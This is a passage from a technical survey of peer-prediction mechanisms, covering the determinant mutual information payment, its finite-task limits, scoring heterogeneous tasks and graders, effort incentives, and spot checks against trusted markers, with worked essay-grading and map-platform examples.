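
det(S · U) = det(S) · det(U).

Suppose she passes a share *a* of the essays that she thinks deserve it and a share *b* of the others. Then det(S) = a − b, and her expected payment is multiplied by (a − b)². If she passes all the essays she thinks deserve it and half of the others, her expected payment falls to a quarter, or 0.0081 points. If she passes every essay, it falls to zero. Only reporting honestly or always swapping the two labels leaves it unchanged. For any number of answers, the determinant of S lies between −1 and 1 and reaches these limits only when S relabels the answers.

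As with Shannon's mutual information, honesty is therefore her best choice whatever her colleague does, and no pair of strategies pays more than both being honest. The mechanism is dominantly truthful, informed truthful and detail-free, as long as strategies are task-independent.

The mechanism can also rank graders by accuracy. With two possible answers, a grader's expected payment for four essays is the square of the excess agreement, which grows with her accuracy. So if two graders are compared with the same third person, the more accurate one has a higher expected payment. Kong proves a general version for three or more informative graders whose reports are independent given the correct answer.

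### Where the determinant is weak

In the photograph example, correlated agreement had to treat "ape" and "monkey" as the same answer, but the determinant mechanism rewards labellers for distinguishing them. Honest labellers expect about 0.0013 points from six photographs, while labellers who call every ape a monkey earn nothing because they leave a row of the table empty.

Labellers who honestly cannot tell apes from monkeys also earn nothing on average, even if they recognise every leopard. More generally, the payment averages zero whenever a labeller can learn no more about her colleague's report from one signal than from a mixture of her other signals.

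Payments also become rare as the number of possible answers grows. Suppose two graders always agree and use five equally common grades. In a batch of ten essays, they earn something only if all five grades appear in each half, which happens in about one batch in 680. The guarantees concern average payments, and a grader who honestly marks a single batch will almost certainly earn nothing.

With two possible answers, a grader's noise affects her payment only through a − b, so a grader who passes half of the essays that looked like fails earns the same as one who reverses a random quarter of all her marks. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (Kong, 2021) shows how to pay two such graders differently, using *volume mutual information*. This measures how informative a grader's reports are by the volume of all the joint distributions she could produce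 by garbling them, since more informative reports can produce more distributions.

When there are two possible answers and all distributions count equally, the volume is proportional to the determinant. Weighting some distributions more heavily gives other measures, and if the weights are polynomial, the number of tasks required stays finite. One such payment for two possible answers uses eight tasks and gives most weight to distributions close to coin-tossing. It penalises the one-sided leniency more heavily than the random reversals.

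Kong wanted to buy effort cheaply. The truthful scheme that does this best pays a fixed sum if the reports are at least as informative as some target, and nothing otherwise. That scheme would need infinitely many tasks, but concentrating the weights around the target approximates it with finitely many. Like the original mechanism, this extension assumes task-independent strategies.

### Reading the whole batch first

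Shuffling justifies that assumption for correlated agreement but not here, because the determinant payment is not linear in the frequencies of the report pairs. The joint-disjoint repair does not apply either. In June 2026, Frongillo proved that a grader still cannot gain by reading the whole batch before marking it if her colleagues use task-independent strategies.

The proof is short for two answers and four essays. Let p(pass) be the probability that her colleague passes an essay that she thinks deserves it, and p(fail) the probability that he passes one that she thinks does not. Consider one half of the batch:

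- If she gives both essays the same mark, the determinant is zero.
- If she passes the first and fails the second, the determinant is 1 when he does the same and −1 when he does the reverse. Its average is the difference between his chances of passing the first essay and the second.
- If both essays struck her as equally good, these chances are equal and the average is zero again.

A half therefore matters only if her two verdicts differ and her two marks differ. If she matches her marks to her verdicts, the half averages p(pass) − p(fail). If she reverses them, it averages the negative of that. The payment is the product of the two halves, so she does best by matching in both or reversing in both. For graders who are right 80% of the time, the difference is 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36, so an honest grader earns an average of 0.36², or about 0.13 points, when both halves matter. In a balanced batch,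 that happens a quarter of the time, which gives the overall average of 0.0324.

Frongillo extends the result to any number of answers and any division with at least C tasks in each part. But with three or more answers, more strategies have the same expected payment as honesty. A grader who knows where the halves are could report honestly in one and rotate the labels in the other, writing "middle" for low, "high" for middle and "low" for high. A rotation is two swaps, which leave the sign of the determinant unchanged, so she expects the same payment. The school could not recover her honest answers by relabelling her whole batch in the same way.

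### When verdicts are finer than marks

In three quarters of balanced four-essay batches, the grader's expected score is zero whatever she writes. Honesty is optimal in those batches only because every other report is equally good, and small differences between essays can break the tie. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) studies graders who form a numerical impression of each essay but may report only "pass" or "fail".

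In one example from Frongillo and colleagues, the pass mark is zero and a grader's impressions of four essays are 10, −10, −10 and −1. Her honest marks are pass, fail, fail, fail, which are certain to earn nothing because the last two are the same. If she passes the fourth essay instead, she earns a point whenever her colleague also passes it, so her expected payment is about 0.28. She knows that her colleague will almost certainly fail the third essay but might pass the fourth. If her impressions could only be "pass" or "fail", those two essays would have looked the same to her.

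The school also loses control of the pass mark, even when graders apply one threshold to the whole batch. In the model where graders' impressions follow a bell curve, the only stable equilibrium is for graders to pass half of the essays. If half the variance in each grader's impressions is noise and her colleague passes only the top 16%, her best threshold passes the top 39%. As graders keep adjusting to one another, the share they pass rises towards half.

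### Two graders with a pattern

Frongillo's theorem requires colleagues to use task-independent strategies, and an example shows why. Suppose two graders always reach the same verdict and each essay is equally likely to deserve a pass or a fail. If both graders are honest, the determinant for a half is 1 when its two essays get different verdicts and 0 otherwise. They are paid only when this happens in both halves, so each grader expects 1/4 of a point.

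Suppose both graders write "pass, fail, pass, fail" without reading anything. Each determinant is 1, and each grader earns one point every time. If only her colleague follows the pattern, she expects zero points for marking honestly and one point for following it too. The mechanism is therefore neither dominantly truthful nor informed truthful if graders can use such strategies.

The advantage of alternating marks almost disappears in a large batch if the graders agree perfectly on the essays. With 100 essays, they earn only 4% more by alternating than by marking honestly. But graders who are right 80% of the time earn about eight times as much by alternating as by marking honestly, because they can agree perfectly on the pattern but not on the essays.

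The original payment also depends on how the school halves the batch. Aznag and colleagues average the payment over all possible divisions, which gives it the lowest variance of any unbiased payment with the same number of tasks. With four essays, this reduces the pattern's payment from 1 to 2/3 of a point, still well above 1/4.

### What shuffling can and cannot prevent

Frongillo's example relies on both graders seeing the essays in the same order, while Kong's mechanism gives each agent an independent random order. The effect of shuffling on the example is inferred from the payment rule and is not part of Frongillo's proof. If her colleague alternates his marks in his own shuffled order, he is as likely to give the two essays in either half one pair of marks as the same pair swapped. Whatever marks she gives, each possible gain is balanced by an equally likely loss, so her expected payment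 is zero.

The same reasoning covers graders who read all four essays and then adjust their marks based on the whole set. If a grader can tell the essays apart only by her verdicts, swapping two essays in a half also swaps her marks on them and reverses the sign of the determinant. Two essays with the same verdict therefore contribute nothing on average, and two with different verdicts contribute at most what honest marks would. With separate shuffles, no such pair of graders can expect to score higher than an honest pair.

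Shuffling fails if both graders can tell the essays apart by something other than their verdicts. Suppose each passes the two longest essays and fails the other two. Shuffling doesn't change an essay's length, so their marks still match. The two longest essays fall in different halves of the pile two thirds of the time, and each grader then earns a point.

| What both graders do with four essays | Same order | Separate shuffles |
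|---|---|---|
| Report honestly, each right 80% of the time | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Report honestly, each always right | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Write "pass, fail, pass, fail" | 1.00 | 0 |
| Pass the two longest essays | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The graders do not need to compare lengths within the batch. If both pass every essay above the typical length, they apply the same rule to every essay and still expect 0.25 points, nearly eight times what the 80% graders earn by reading.

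### Limits on every finite-task payment

Two papers from 2026 show that other payments can do little to reduce the number of essays needed or avoid the determinant's blind spots. The probability of any particular set of marks on ℓ essays is a product of ℓ entries of the table U, so the expected value of any payment based on those marks is a polynomial in the entries, of degree at most ℓ.

*Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* considers payments that average zero when reports are unrelated and never reward garbling, whatever the distribution of signals. If both agents have *n* possible signals, the expected payment must contain the squared determinant as a factor. The squared determinant has degree 2*n*, so any such payment needs at least 2*n* tasks, and Kong's mechanism achieves this minimum. Every such payment also averages zero whenever the determinant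 is zero, so none of them can reward, on average, the labellers who recognise only leopards.

The result is more restrictive when the agents have different numbers of possible signals. Suppose one agent gives one to five stars and the other gives only "pass" or "fail". The first agent's most informative reports would reveal the second's mark exactly, using only two of the five ratings. The paper proves that an agent's expected payment must be zero whenever one of that agent's possible signals never occurs, so even these reports earn the first agent nothing. All the first agent's other reports are garbled versions of these and cannot earn more. Under any finite-task mechanism with these properties, at least one agent's expected payment is therefore never positive.

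In the proofs, agents can deviate only by applying the same garbling to each task separately. The limits still hold if the school also wants to rule out gains from batch-dependent strategies, because that is a stricter requirement.

A school can avoid these limits by guarding against fewer kinds of misreporting. The same paper gives a four-task payment that works for any numbers of signals and is positive on average whenever the reports are related. But it discourages only relabelling signals, ignoring them, and mixtures of the two. In one example with three possible signals, an agent who reports two of them as the same signal raises her expected payment from 1/12 to 1/9.

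Aznag and colleagues prove that no payment of this kind works with three or fewer tasks. With two possible answers and four or five tasks, the squared determinant is the only measure available, apart from rescaled versions of it. With six tasks, there are others, including one that multiplies the squared determinant by a factor that grows as the marks become more lopsided. In the batch where 90% of the essays deserve a pass, this factor is about 1.46, which makes up a little of what honest graders lose when fails are rare.

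The school can use fewer tasks on average if it decides when to stop as it goes along. For instance, if the first three essays all receive the same pair of marks, the four-essay payment will be zero whatever marks the fourth receives, so the school can skip it. Aznag and colleagues construct another payment that uses three tasks on average. The school starts with two essays. If each grader gives both essays the same mark, the school keeps sending more until she repeats that mark, and pays her one point less than the number of extra essays.

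These results assume task-independent strategies. Aznag and colleagues point out that without this assumption, a grader who has passed the first two essays, and whose colleague has given them the same marks, can fail every essay that follows. Each of those essays adds a point to her eventual payment, and she can write "pass" when she no longer wants to mark.

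## Mixed batches: tasks that differ in kind and difficulty

All the guarantees so far assume that the tasks in a batch look alike until somebody does them. Designers still rely on this assumption, including Frongillo (2026) and Witt and colleagues (2026). It suits a pile of essays on one topic, but not an online map that asks its users whether a restaurant is noisy, whether it serves wine and whether a wheelchair user can get in. People can often guess the usual answer to such a question without visiting the restaurant. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (Mandal, Leifer and colleagues, 2016) adapted correlated agreement to this setting.

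### How pooling rewards the usual answer

Suppose a map platform asks equal numbers of two kinds of question. The true answer is "yes" for 90% of kind A questions and 10% of kind B questions. Two users visit the same places, and each observes the truth 80% of the time. The platform pays for excess agreement and picks its penalty tasks from the whole batch.

Half of all honest answers are "yes", so honest users earn 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18 points, the same as with a balanced batch of essays. But a user can ignore what she saw and write "yes" to every question of kind A and "no" to every question of kind B. Her answers then match an honest colleague's 74% of the time, so she earns 0.74 − 0.50 = 0.24. If both users do this, they earn 1.00 − 0.50 = 0.50.

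Her gain comes from the 26% of questions on which her observation contradicts the usual answer. An honest colleague still gives the usual answer to 62% of these, and her expected penalty is 0.50 whatever she writes. She therefore scores higher by giving the usual answer than by reporting what she saw, as she did under plain agreement.

The defences from the earlier cases do not help here. Shuffling doesn't change a question's content. In the joint-disjoint framework, the colleague still answers "yes" half the time on a question the user has not seen, so she still earns 0.24 by giving the usual answer. Under the determinant mechanism with four questions, honest users expect 0.03 points. A user who gives the usual answers expects 0.06 if her colleague is honest and 0.25 if he also gives the usual answers.

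A platform that knows each task's kind can fix this by choosing penalty tasks of the same kind as the bonus task. These groups of similar tasks are called *strata*.

| What the users do | Penalty tasks from the whole batch | Penalty tasks from the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | 0.18 | 0.065 |
| She gives the usual answer, he is honest | 0.24 | 0 |
| Both give the usual answer | 0.50 | 0 |

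Within one kind of question, always giving the usual answer means giving a constant answer, which earns nothing. Honest users also earn much less than they did under pooling, because 0.115 points of their pooled payment rewarded them for agreeing on which kind of question the platform had asked, which it already knew. To keep the reward for a visit at 0.18, the platform must make each point worth nearly three times as much.

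### A score matrix for each question

Mandal and colleagues chose a different repair, which still takes the penalty tasks from other questions but changes the scores. They begin with an example in which correlated agreement fails. A platform asks three yes-or-no questions, and users see "yes" 62% of the time on two of them and 84% of the time on the third. The platform takes the score matrix from the bonus question's own Delta matrix but picks the penalty tasks from the other two questions. Averaged over the three possible bonus questions, the expected score is −0.08 for honest users and 0.15 for a user who always writes "no" and is paired with an honest user. This happens because the scores allow for chance agreement on the bonus question, while the penalty measures chance agreement on the other two.

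Their *correlated agreement mechanism for heterogeneous tasks* (CAH) uses the same questions for both. For a bonus question b, it computes

Δ_b(i, j) = Pr_b[i, j] − average of Pr_k[i] · Pr_l[j],

where the average runs over all pairs of different questions k and l other than b. The scores then follow the signs of the entries, as in the original mechanism, so honest users again collect exactly the positive ones. In the three-question example, honest users now earn 0.19 points. With an honest colleague, a user who always writes "no" earns nothing.

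A user who always writes "yes" still earns 0.15. The entries of the new matrix must sum to zero overall but not within each column, so a constant answer can have a positive expected payment. Mandal and colleagues prove that this payment is always lower than the honest payment if every question's matrix is symmetric and has no zero entries. Under these conditions, CAH is informed truthful. Honesty beats every strategy except a shared relabelling if, in addition, the entries for identical answers are always positive and the entries for each pair of different answers have a negative sum across the questions.

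These results require signals on different questions to be independent. Signals on "Does this restaurant serve alcohol?" and "Does it serve wine?" violate this requirement. For such cases, Mandal and colleagues replace the product Pr_k[i] · Pr_l[j] with the joint probability that one user sees i on question k and another sees j on question l.

The platform can also estimate the matrices from the users' answers. With *n* possible answers and *m* questions, the paper gives a sufficient number of users per question of the order of

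n · log(m/δ) / ε²

for no strategies to earn more than ε above honesty, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 102 yes-or-no questions, a tolerance of 0.05 points and 95% confidence, that is about 6,100 users per question, before an unstated constant factor. If the platform asks the same type of question about 100 places, it needs only about a tenth as many users for each. Even so, the formula may be optimistic. It treats the roughly *q*² pairs of answers from *q* users as independent samples, although each user's answer appears in many pairs.

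### Users can read the question

The proof for CAH assumes that a user turns observations into answers by the same rule for every question. Whatever she observes, she may write "yes" everywhere, but not "yes" to the wine question and "no" to the wheelchair question. Shnayder and colleagues showed that this restriction is harmless when tasks are equivalent and arrive in random order. Mandal and colleagues acknowledge that it may matter when tasks differ, and leave strategies that vary by question for future work.

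It matters a great deal in the example with two kinds of question. In a large batch, the CAH matrix entries for a question of kind A are +0.33 for two "yes" answers, −0.09 for each mixed pair and −0.15 for two "no" answers. So only two "yes" answers score on kind A and, by symmetry, only two "no" answers score on kind B. Honest users earn 0.33 points. A user who gives the usual answer earns 0.74 − 0.25 = 0.49 if her colleague is honest, and 0.75 if they both give the usual answer.

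CAH thus protects the platform from users who answer without reading the question, but not from those who read it and give the usual answer without considering the place. A platform that knows the kinds of task well enough to run CAH could instead compare answers to the same question about different places, so that giving the usual answer pays nothing.

### Simulations on a map platform's data

Mandal and colleagues tested CAH on data from an unnamed map platform. Its users answered questions about restaurants, bars, cafes and public places, and earned up to five points per place for their contributions. The data contain counts of answer pairs for 143 questions in 51 regions. Each of the 204 combinations of region and business type has data for between 75 and 135 questions, which gives about 20,885 types of task in all. The researchers dropped "not sure" answers and treated the observed frequencies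 as the true distribution of honest signals. They picked penalty tasks from other questions about the same type of business in the same region.

They compared CAH with two mechanisms that pay more for agreement on rare answers. The *robust peer truth serum* pays 1/Pr[i] when two users agree on answer i, and a mechanism by Vijay Kamble and colleagues pays 1/√Pr[i, i]. The simulated users answered honestly, always said "yes", always said "no", or tossed a coin.

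When 80% of users were honest and the rest all used the same other strategy, being honest earned a user more than that strategy under CAH in all 204 combinations. A user could gain by tossing a coin under both the truth serum and Kamble's mechanism, and by always writing "no" under the truth serum. CAH also paid more when everybody was honest than when any share of users adopted one of the three other strategies. Honest users earned less on subjective questions, such as whether a place is noisy, than on factual ones, such as whether it has free Wi-Fi.

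None of the simulated users followed the strategy of giving each question's usual answer. That strategy can score higher than honesty in the example above, so the simulations do not show that CAH would still favour honesty when users read the questions.

### When only the users see the kinds

Scoring within strata requires the platform to see every difference that the users see. Suppose the platform can't observe the kinds directly and makes some errors when it sorts the questions into two strata. The table shows what users earn in this case if they recognise the true kinds.

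| Share of questions in the right stratum | Both are honest | She gives the usual answer, he is honest | Both give the usual answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no better than pooling) | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.065 | 0 | 0 |

When 90% of the questions are in the right stratum, a single user no longer gains by giving the usual answer, but two users still do better if they both give it than if they both answer honestly.

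Liu and Chen (2017), in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, try to learn such differences from the tasks' features. Most workers label an item that nobody else labels. The mechanism trains a classifier on the other workers' labels and compares each worker's label with the classifier's prediction for the same item. A few items go to two workers, so the mechanism can estimate how often workers err and correct both the training and the payment for these errors. Liu and Chen prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the best available classifier does better than guessing and the mechanism has enough data. The mechanism can also detect when all workers swap the two labels, because Liu and Chen assume that the designer knows how common each true label is.

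However, their proof covers only workers who base their reports on the label they observed and not on the item's features. In the two-kind example, the best classifier predicts the usual answer. If a wrong prediction counts as one unit of loss, then after the correction for 20% errors, a worker gains 1/3 of a point for agreeing with the classifier and loses 4/3 for disagreeing. Honest workers agree with it 74% of the time, so their expected score is −0.10 points. A worker who recognises the kind and copies the prediction always earns 1/3. Liu and Chen's mechanism therefore uses the features to improve the comparison but also rewards workers for using them instead of their own observations.

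The platform could instead ask users to report the features it cannot see. *Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (2018) has users report an easily visible feature, such as essay length, as well as their judgement. The platform can then limit payment to the agreement that remains among tasks with the same feature value. This is called *conditional mutual information*, and *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) describes it as a partial solution. It cannot be a complete one because, without further assumptions, no payment based on reports alone can distinguish an easy shared feature from the judgement the platform wants.

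### Hard tasks pay almost nothing

Tasks can also differ in difficulty while having the same expected answer. Suppose half of a school's essays deserve a pass, and graders can see at a glance which essays are easy to judge. A grader who reads carefully is right 95% of the time on easy essays and 55% of the time on hard ones. Excess agreement then gives two honest graders 2 · 0.9² · 0.25 = 0.405 points for an easy essay and 2 · 0.1² · 0.25 = 0.005 for a hard one.

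If the batch contains equal numbers of easy and hard essays, a grader who reads only the easy ones and tosses a coin for the hard ones keeps 98.8% of her expected pay. She skips the hard essays if she values the effort of reading one at more than 0.005 points. Dasgupta and Ghosh's model lets graders choose their effort separately for each essay, but their proof that honest effort is an equilibrium requires that no grader can identify an essay on which her colleagues will be less accurate than usual. They point out that visible difficulty gives graders "clear incentives to shirk on harder tasks" and leave the design of a better mechanism open.

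Hard essays also make an easily visible cue more tempting. Suppose half the essays in the batch are long, and passing the long ones and failing the short ones gives the right mark 60% of the time, whether the essays are easy or hard.

| What the graders do | Easy essay | Hard essay |
|---|---|---|
| Both read and report honestly | 0.405 | 0.005 |
| She marks by length, he is honest | 0.09 | 0.01 |
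| Both mark by length | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If one grader alone switches from reading to grading by length, she loses most of her payment on an easy essay. On a hard essay, she doubles her payment and saves the effort of reading. If both graders switch, they earn 100 times as much as they would by reading.

The school could score hard essays separately and make each point worth 81 times as much, so that honest work on them pays as much as on easy ones. But this would also make the reward for using a shared cue 81 times as large. Two graders who mark hard essays by length would earn the equivalent of 40.5 points per essay, compared with 0.405 for reading them. The higher payment makes sense only if the school can prevent graders from using the cue.

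### Buying effort on particular tasks

With an answer key, the difference between easy and hard tasks is much smaller. In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) study an instructor who knows the answers but cannot see which exercises a student works on. Each yes-or-no exercise has its own cost of effort *c* and probability *p* that effort reveals the answer, and without effort the student can only guess.

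To make the student work on a single exercise, the instructor must offer a maximum reward of at least 2c/p. The rule that achieves this minimum gives the full reward for a correct answer, half for "I don't know", and nothing for a wrong answer. A student who makes no effort expects c/p whether she guesses or admits ignorance. A student who works expects c/p + c, and the extra c exactly offsets her cost of effort.

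A student who learns the answer with probability 0.9 and otherwise guesses is right 95% of the time. If the probability is 0.1, she is right 55% of the time. These are the accuracies in the essay example. With an answer key, the required rewards are about 2.2c for easy essays and 20c for hard ones. With excess agreement, each point must be worth about 2.5c for easy essays and 200c for hard ones. The reward for hard essays must therefore be nine times as large as for easy ones with an answer key, but 81 times as large when graders are compared with a colleague, because the colleague also struggles with the hard essays.

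The instructor's total reward is limited, so Hartline and colleagues also ask which exercises she should assign. They prove that one of two simple rules always achieves at least a fixed fraction of the best possible value. The first rule adds up separate scores for the exercises and caps the total. The second gives full marks if the student's reports reach a threshold and nothing otherwise. Under either rule, she may have to leave out exercises that require too much reward to motivate.

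*Learning to Incentivize* (2016) models effort when workers are paid for agreement. Each worker's cost of effort varies randomly from task to task, but effort raises accuracy by the same amount on all of them. A worker makes an effort when the expected increase in her payment exceeds her cost, so a larger bonus leads her to make an effort on more of the costly tasks. Hard tasks in this model have a high cost of effort, but careful work on them is still informative. The model therefore doesn't cover essays that even a careful grader judges little better than chance.

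Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study tasks that rarely need any effort. Human annotators check labels suggested by an AI system, which is wrong with a small probability *p*. An annotator who accepts every suggestion is almost always right, and two who do so always agree. Yin and colleagues prove that if payments depend only on accuracy, including accuracy measured by agreement with other annotators, the payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as *p* approaches zero. If payments are linear in accuracy and annotators are risk-neutral, the required payment grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*.

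Their solution is to plant errors. On a random share ρ of the items, the annotator sees a suggestion that the employer knows to be wrong, and earns a bonus for correcting it. Suppose an annotator's effort equals her chance of catching an error and costs her half the square of that chance. If the AI system errs on 1% of items and the employer wants her to catch half the errors, a bonus for every correct label would have to be 50 units, and she would earn it on nearly every item. If the employer instead plants errors in 5% of items and pays only for catching those, a bonus of 10 units is enough, for an average payment of 0.25 units per item.

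The employer can also raise the bonus for items that look difficult, such as those where the AI system's reported confidence is low. Unlike larger payments for agreement, this does not reward annotators for making the same mistake, because the employer knows the correct label. It requires planted errors that annotators cannot distinguish from ordinary items, since otherwise they would work only on the planted ones.

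### Graders who differ in kind

Graders differ too. Some use only the top and bottom grades, and others may misunderstand the scale and reverse it. Using a single score matrix then gives many pairs of graders the wrong scores. *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Users* (Agarwal, Mandal and colleagues, 2020) cites a proof by Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings that no mechanism collecting only signals can strictly reward honesty in such a population without knowing how the signals are distributed. Its mechanism therefore estimates the distributions from reports on many tasks.

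Estimating a separate Delta matrix for every pair of 1,000 graders would require 499,500 matrices. Agarwal and colleagues instead sort the graders into clusters with similar patterns of reports and estimate one average matrix for each pair of clusters, including each cluster paired with itself, so ten clusters require only 55 matrices. The mechanism then scores two graders using the signs of the entries in their clusters' matrix.

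In an example with four graders and two possible marks, the first two graders tend to agree with each other, as do the last two, but graders from different pairs tend to disagree. Each Delta matrix has one number in both diagonal entries and the negative of that number in the other two. The diagonal number is 0.15 within each pair. Across the pairs, it is −0.15 in two cases and −0.05 in the other two, averaging −0.10. Under plain matching, the first grader would lose 0.03 points per task on average by being honest, because she meets a grader from the other pair two thirds of the time. With the two clusters, she would earn 0.23.

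The guarantee depends on two errors. The clustering error ε₁ is the largest total difference, across all pairs of graders, between a pair's own matrix and the average for their clusters. The second error, ε₂, is the largest total error in estimating those averages. Agarwal and colleagues prove that no strategies earn more than ε₁ + ε₂ above what honesty earns, and that uninformative strategies earn strictly less than honesty. In the example, ε₁ is 0.2, since each of four entries can be off by 0.05. But the mechanism uses only the entries' signs, which are all correct here, so with accurate estimates honest graders lose nothing. Agarwal and colleagues also found that a fairly small number of clusters kept the clustering error small on eight sets of labels from crowdsourcing platforms.

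The graders must not be able to work out who their likely peers are, and the tasks must still look alike beforehand. Mandal and colleagues listed a mechanism that handles differences in both tasks and graders as future work, and clustering alone does not provide one. Suppose some graders in the balanced batch read the essays while others mark by length, which is unrelated to quality in this batch. Two readers earn 0.18 points, two length-markers earn 0.50, and a mixed pair earns nothing. Clustering can separate the two groups, but it does not change these scores. With randomly chosen peers, marking by length earns more than reading if over about 26% of the other graders also mark by length.

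## Peer grading: agreeing on what is easy to see

In several of the earlier examples, two graders who marked essays by length earned 0.50 points per essay, while two who read them earned 0.18. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) proved that no formula that sets graders' points from the students' reports alone can reverse this order in every case. They also argued that a school with a few trusted markers may do better if it stops comparing students with one another.

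### Two signals for every essay

In Gao and colleagues' model, a student can learn about an essay in two ways. She can read it, which takes effort, and judge its quality, which is what the school wants to know. Or she can glance at it and learn something else without effort, such as its length or the number of grammatical mistakes. They analyse the extreme case in which every student sees the same effortless signal and the signal is unrelated to quality. They note that their results extend to effortless signals that students see less clearly or that reveal something about quality.

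In the balanced batch from earlier, readers are right 80% of the time. Suppose also that half of the essays are long, length is unrelated to quality, and the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.06 points. Under excess agreement, two students who read the essays each net 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12 points per essay. Two students who mark by length each net the full 0.50 because they skip the reading.

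Both arrangements are equilibria. If her colleague reads, marking by length earns her nothing, so she does better by reading too. If he marks by length, reading earns her nothing and she loses 0.06.

### Why no formula can tell the signals apart

The first theorem covers every payment that depends only on the students' reports, requires no prior knowledge of how their signals are distributed, and works for any group of three or more. For each such payment, there is a situation in which honest reporting of quality is not the best-paid equilibrium. The proof takes four steps:

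1. Take two kinds of signal, A and B, that students would report honestly in some equilibrium under this payment. Suppose that reporting A pays every student at least as much as reporting B, and pays at least one student more.
2. Imagine a school that wants B, but whose students can also see A.
3. If they all report A, the school receives exactly the marks that honest students would hand in at a school that wanted A. The formula is the same, so the payments are the same.
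4. Reporting A therefore pays nobody less than honestly reporting B, and it pays somebody more.

If no such pair of signals exists, honesty still cannot be better for everybody. Either each student's reward is the same under both signals, or some students get a higher reward from the first signal and others from the second.

Excess agreement can reward students for grading the wrong thing. If a school asked students to sort essays by length, the formula would give honest students 0.50 points. The formula is the same when the school asks them to sort by quality, so students can sort by length instead and still earn 0.50 points.

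The second theorem takes the effort of reading into account. For every payment of this kind, there is then a situation in which every student would be better off if nobody read anything. Suppose students judge at a glance whether an essay is long, and are right only 80% of the time. Their marks by length now have the same statistical pattern as their verdicts on quality, so any formula must give both the same average payment. Under excess agreement, that payment is 0.18 points, but readers are left with 0.12 after the effort of reading is subtracted. This holds even if the school knows exactly how verdicts on quality are distributed, because marks by length have the same distribution.

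Neither theorem requires collusion. Students who have all learned to be impressed by the same kind of prose could produce this pattern without discussing it, as could language models that make the same mistakes. But the theorems do not show that students will settle on the low-effort signal. Honest reading can still be an equilibrium, and laboratory experiments have given conflicting results about which equilibrium people choose.

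### Paying only for checked essays

A school usually has somebody it trusts, such as a teaching assistant, who can mark some of the essays. In the simplest scheme that uses these marks, an assistant checks each essay with probability *p*. If the assistant checks it, the payment to the student grading it depends on how her mark compares with the assistant's. If not, she receives a fixed amount *W* whatever mark she gave.

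Let *c* be the cost of reading, R the expected reward on a checked essay for a student who reads and reports honestly, and G the highest expected reward on a checked essay for one who only glances at it. She prefers to read if

p · R + (1 − p) · W − c ≥ p · G + (1 − p) · W.

The fixed amount cancels, so the minimum checking probability is

p = c / (R − G).

The school must check more often if reading takes more effort, and less often if reading makes a larger difference to the reward.

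Suppose the assistants are right 90% of the time and the school awards one point for matching an assistant's mark. A student who reads matches with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and one who marks by length matches half the time. The gain from reading is therefore 0.24, and the school must check 0.06/0.24 = 25% of the essays. If the assistants were always right, 20% would be enough. If they were right 90% of the time but marking by length gave the right answer 60% of the time, the gain would shrink to 0.16 and the school would have to check 37.5%.

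Simply rewarding a match with the assistant fails in the lopsided batch, as plain agreement between students does, because a student who passes everything unread matches 82% of the time, while a student who reads the essays matches only 74% of the time. Gao and colleagues therefore use excess agreement for their checks too. A student who reads then earns 0.086 points per checked essay and one who passes everything earns nothing, but the school must check about 69% of the essays.

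A student's payment under this scheme does not depend on what the other students do. If the school checks often enough, her best choice is to read the work and report honestly, even if everyone else grades by length.

### Adding the checks to peer prediction

The school could instead reward excess agreement between students on the essays that nobody checks. Gao and colleagues proved that, under a condition met by the mechanisms they examined, this requires at least as many checks as using the assistants' marks alone, even though it also uses the other students' marks.

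Here are a student's expected points per essay in the balanced example, before subtracting the effort of reading. Checked essays are also scored on excess agreement, so marking them by length earns nothing.

| What the students do | Checked essay | Unchecked essay, spot checks alone | Unchecked essay, peer prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both read | 0.24 | W | 0.18 |
| Both mark by length | 0 | W | 0.50 |
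| She reads, he marks by length | 0.24 | W | 0 |

The school wants honest reading to be the best-paid equilibrium. It can achieve this in two ways. It can check so often that marking by length stops being an equilibrium, which means persuading a student to read while everybody else marks by length. She then gives up 0.50 points on each unchecked essay, so the school needs

0.24 · p − 0.06 ≥ 0.50 · (1 − p),

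or checks on 76% of the essays. Alternatively, it can leave that equilibrium in place but make honest reading pay better. Two readers earn 0.32 points less on each unchecked essay than two students who mark by length, so the school needs

0.24 · p − 0.06 ≥ 0.32 · (1 − p),

or checks on 68%. With spot checks alone, the right-hand side is zero and 25% is enough.

The general proof has the same structure. It assumes that, if there were no checks and reading took no effort, marking by the low-effort signal would be an equilibrium and would pay every student at least as much as honest marking. The checks must then make up for the effort of reading and for whatever students lose on the unchecked essays by not using the low-effort signal. If the payment for unchecked essays is fixed, students lose nothing on them.

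Gao and colleagues showed that this condition holds for mechanisms from twelve earlier papers, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues, if the easy-to-see signal takes each value equally often. For mechanisms that also ask students to predict others' reports, the proof requires a symmetric scoring rule. Kong's later determinant mechanism also meets the condition in this example, since it gives 0.25 points for marking by length and 0.03 for honest reading.

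The condition can fail if the easily seen feature splits the batch unevenly. If only 5% of the essays are long, marking by length earns 0.095 points and honest readers keep 0.12, so reading is the better choice even if the school makes no checks. But students can look for another feature that splits the batch more evenly. Gao and colleagues suggest the names of the objects, so students could, for example, pass every essay whose title starts with a letter from the first half of the alphabet.

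The comparison also uses a different standard for each scheme. Spot checks alone must persuade a student who makes no assumptions about her colleagues, while peer prediction must make honesty the equilibrium that earns the most. If the school were confident that everyone else would read, peer prediction would need no checks in this example, because reading earns 0.18 points and takes effort worth 0.06.

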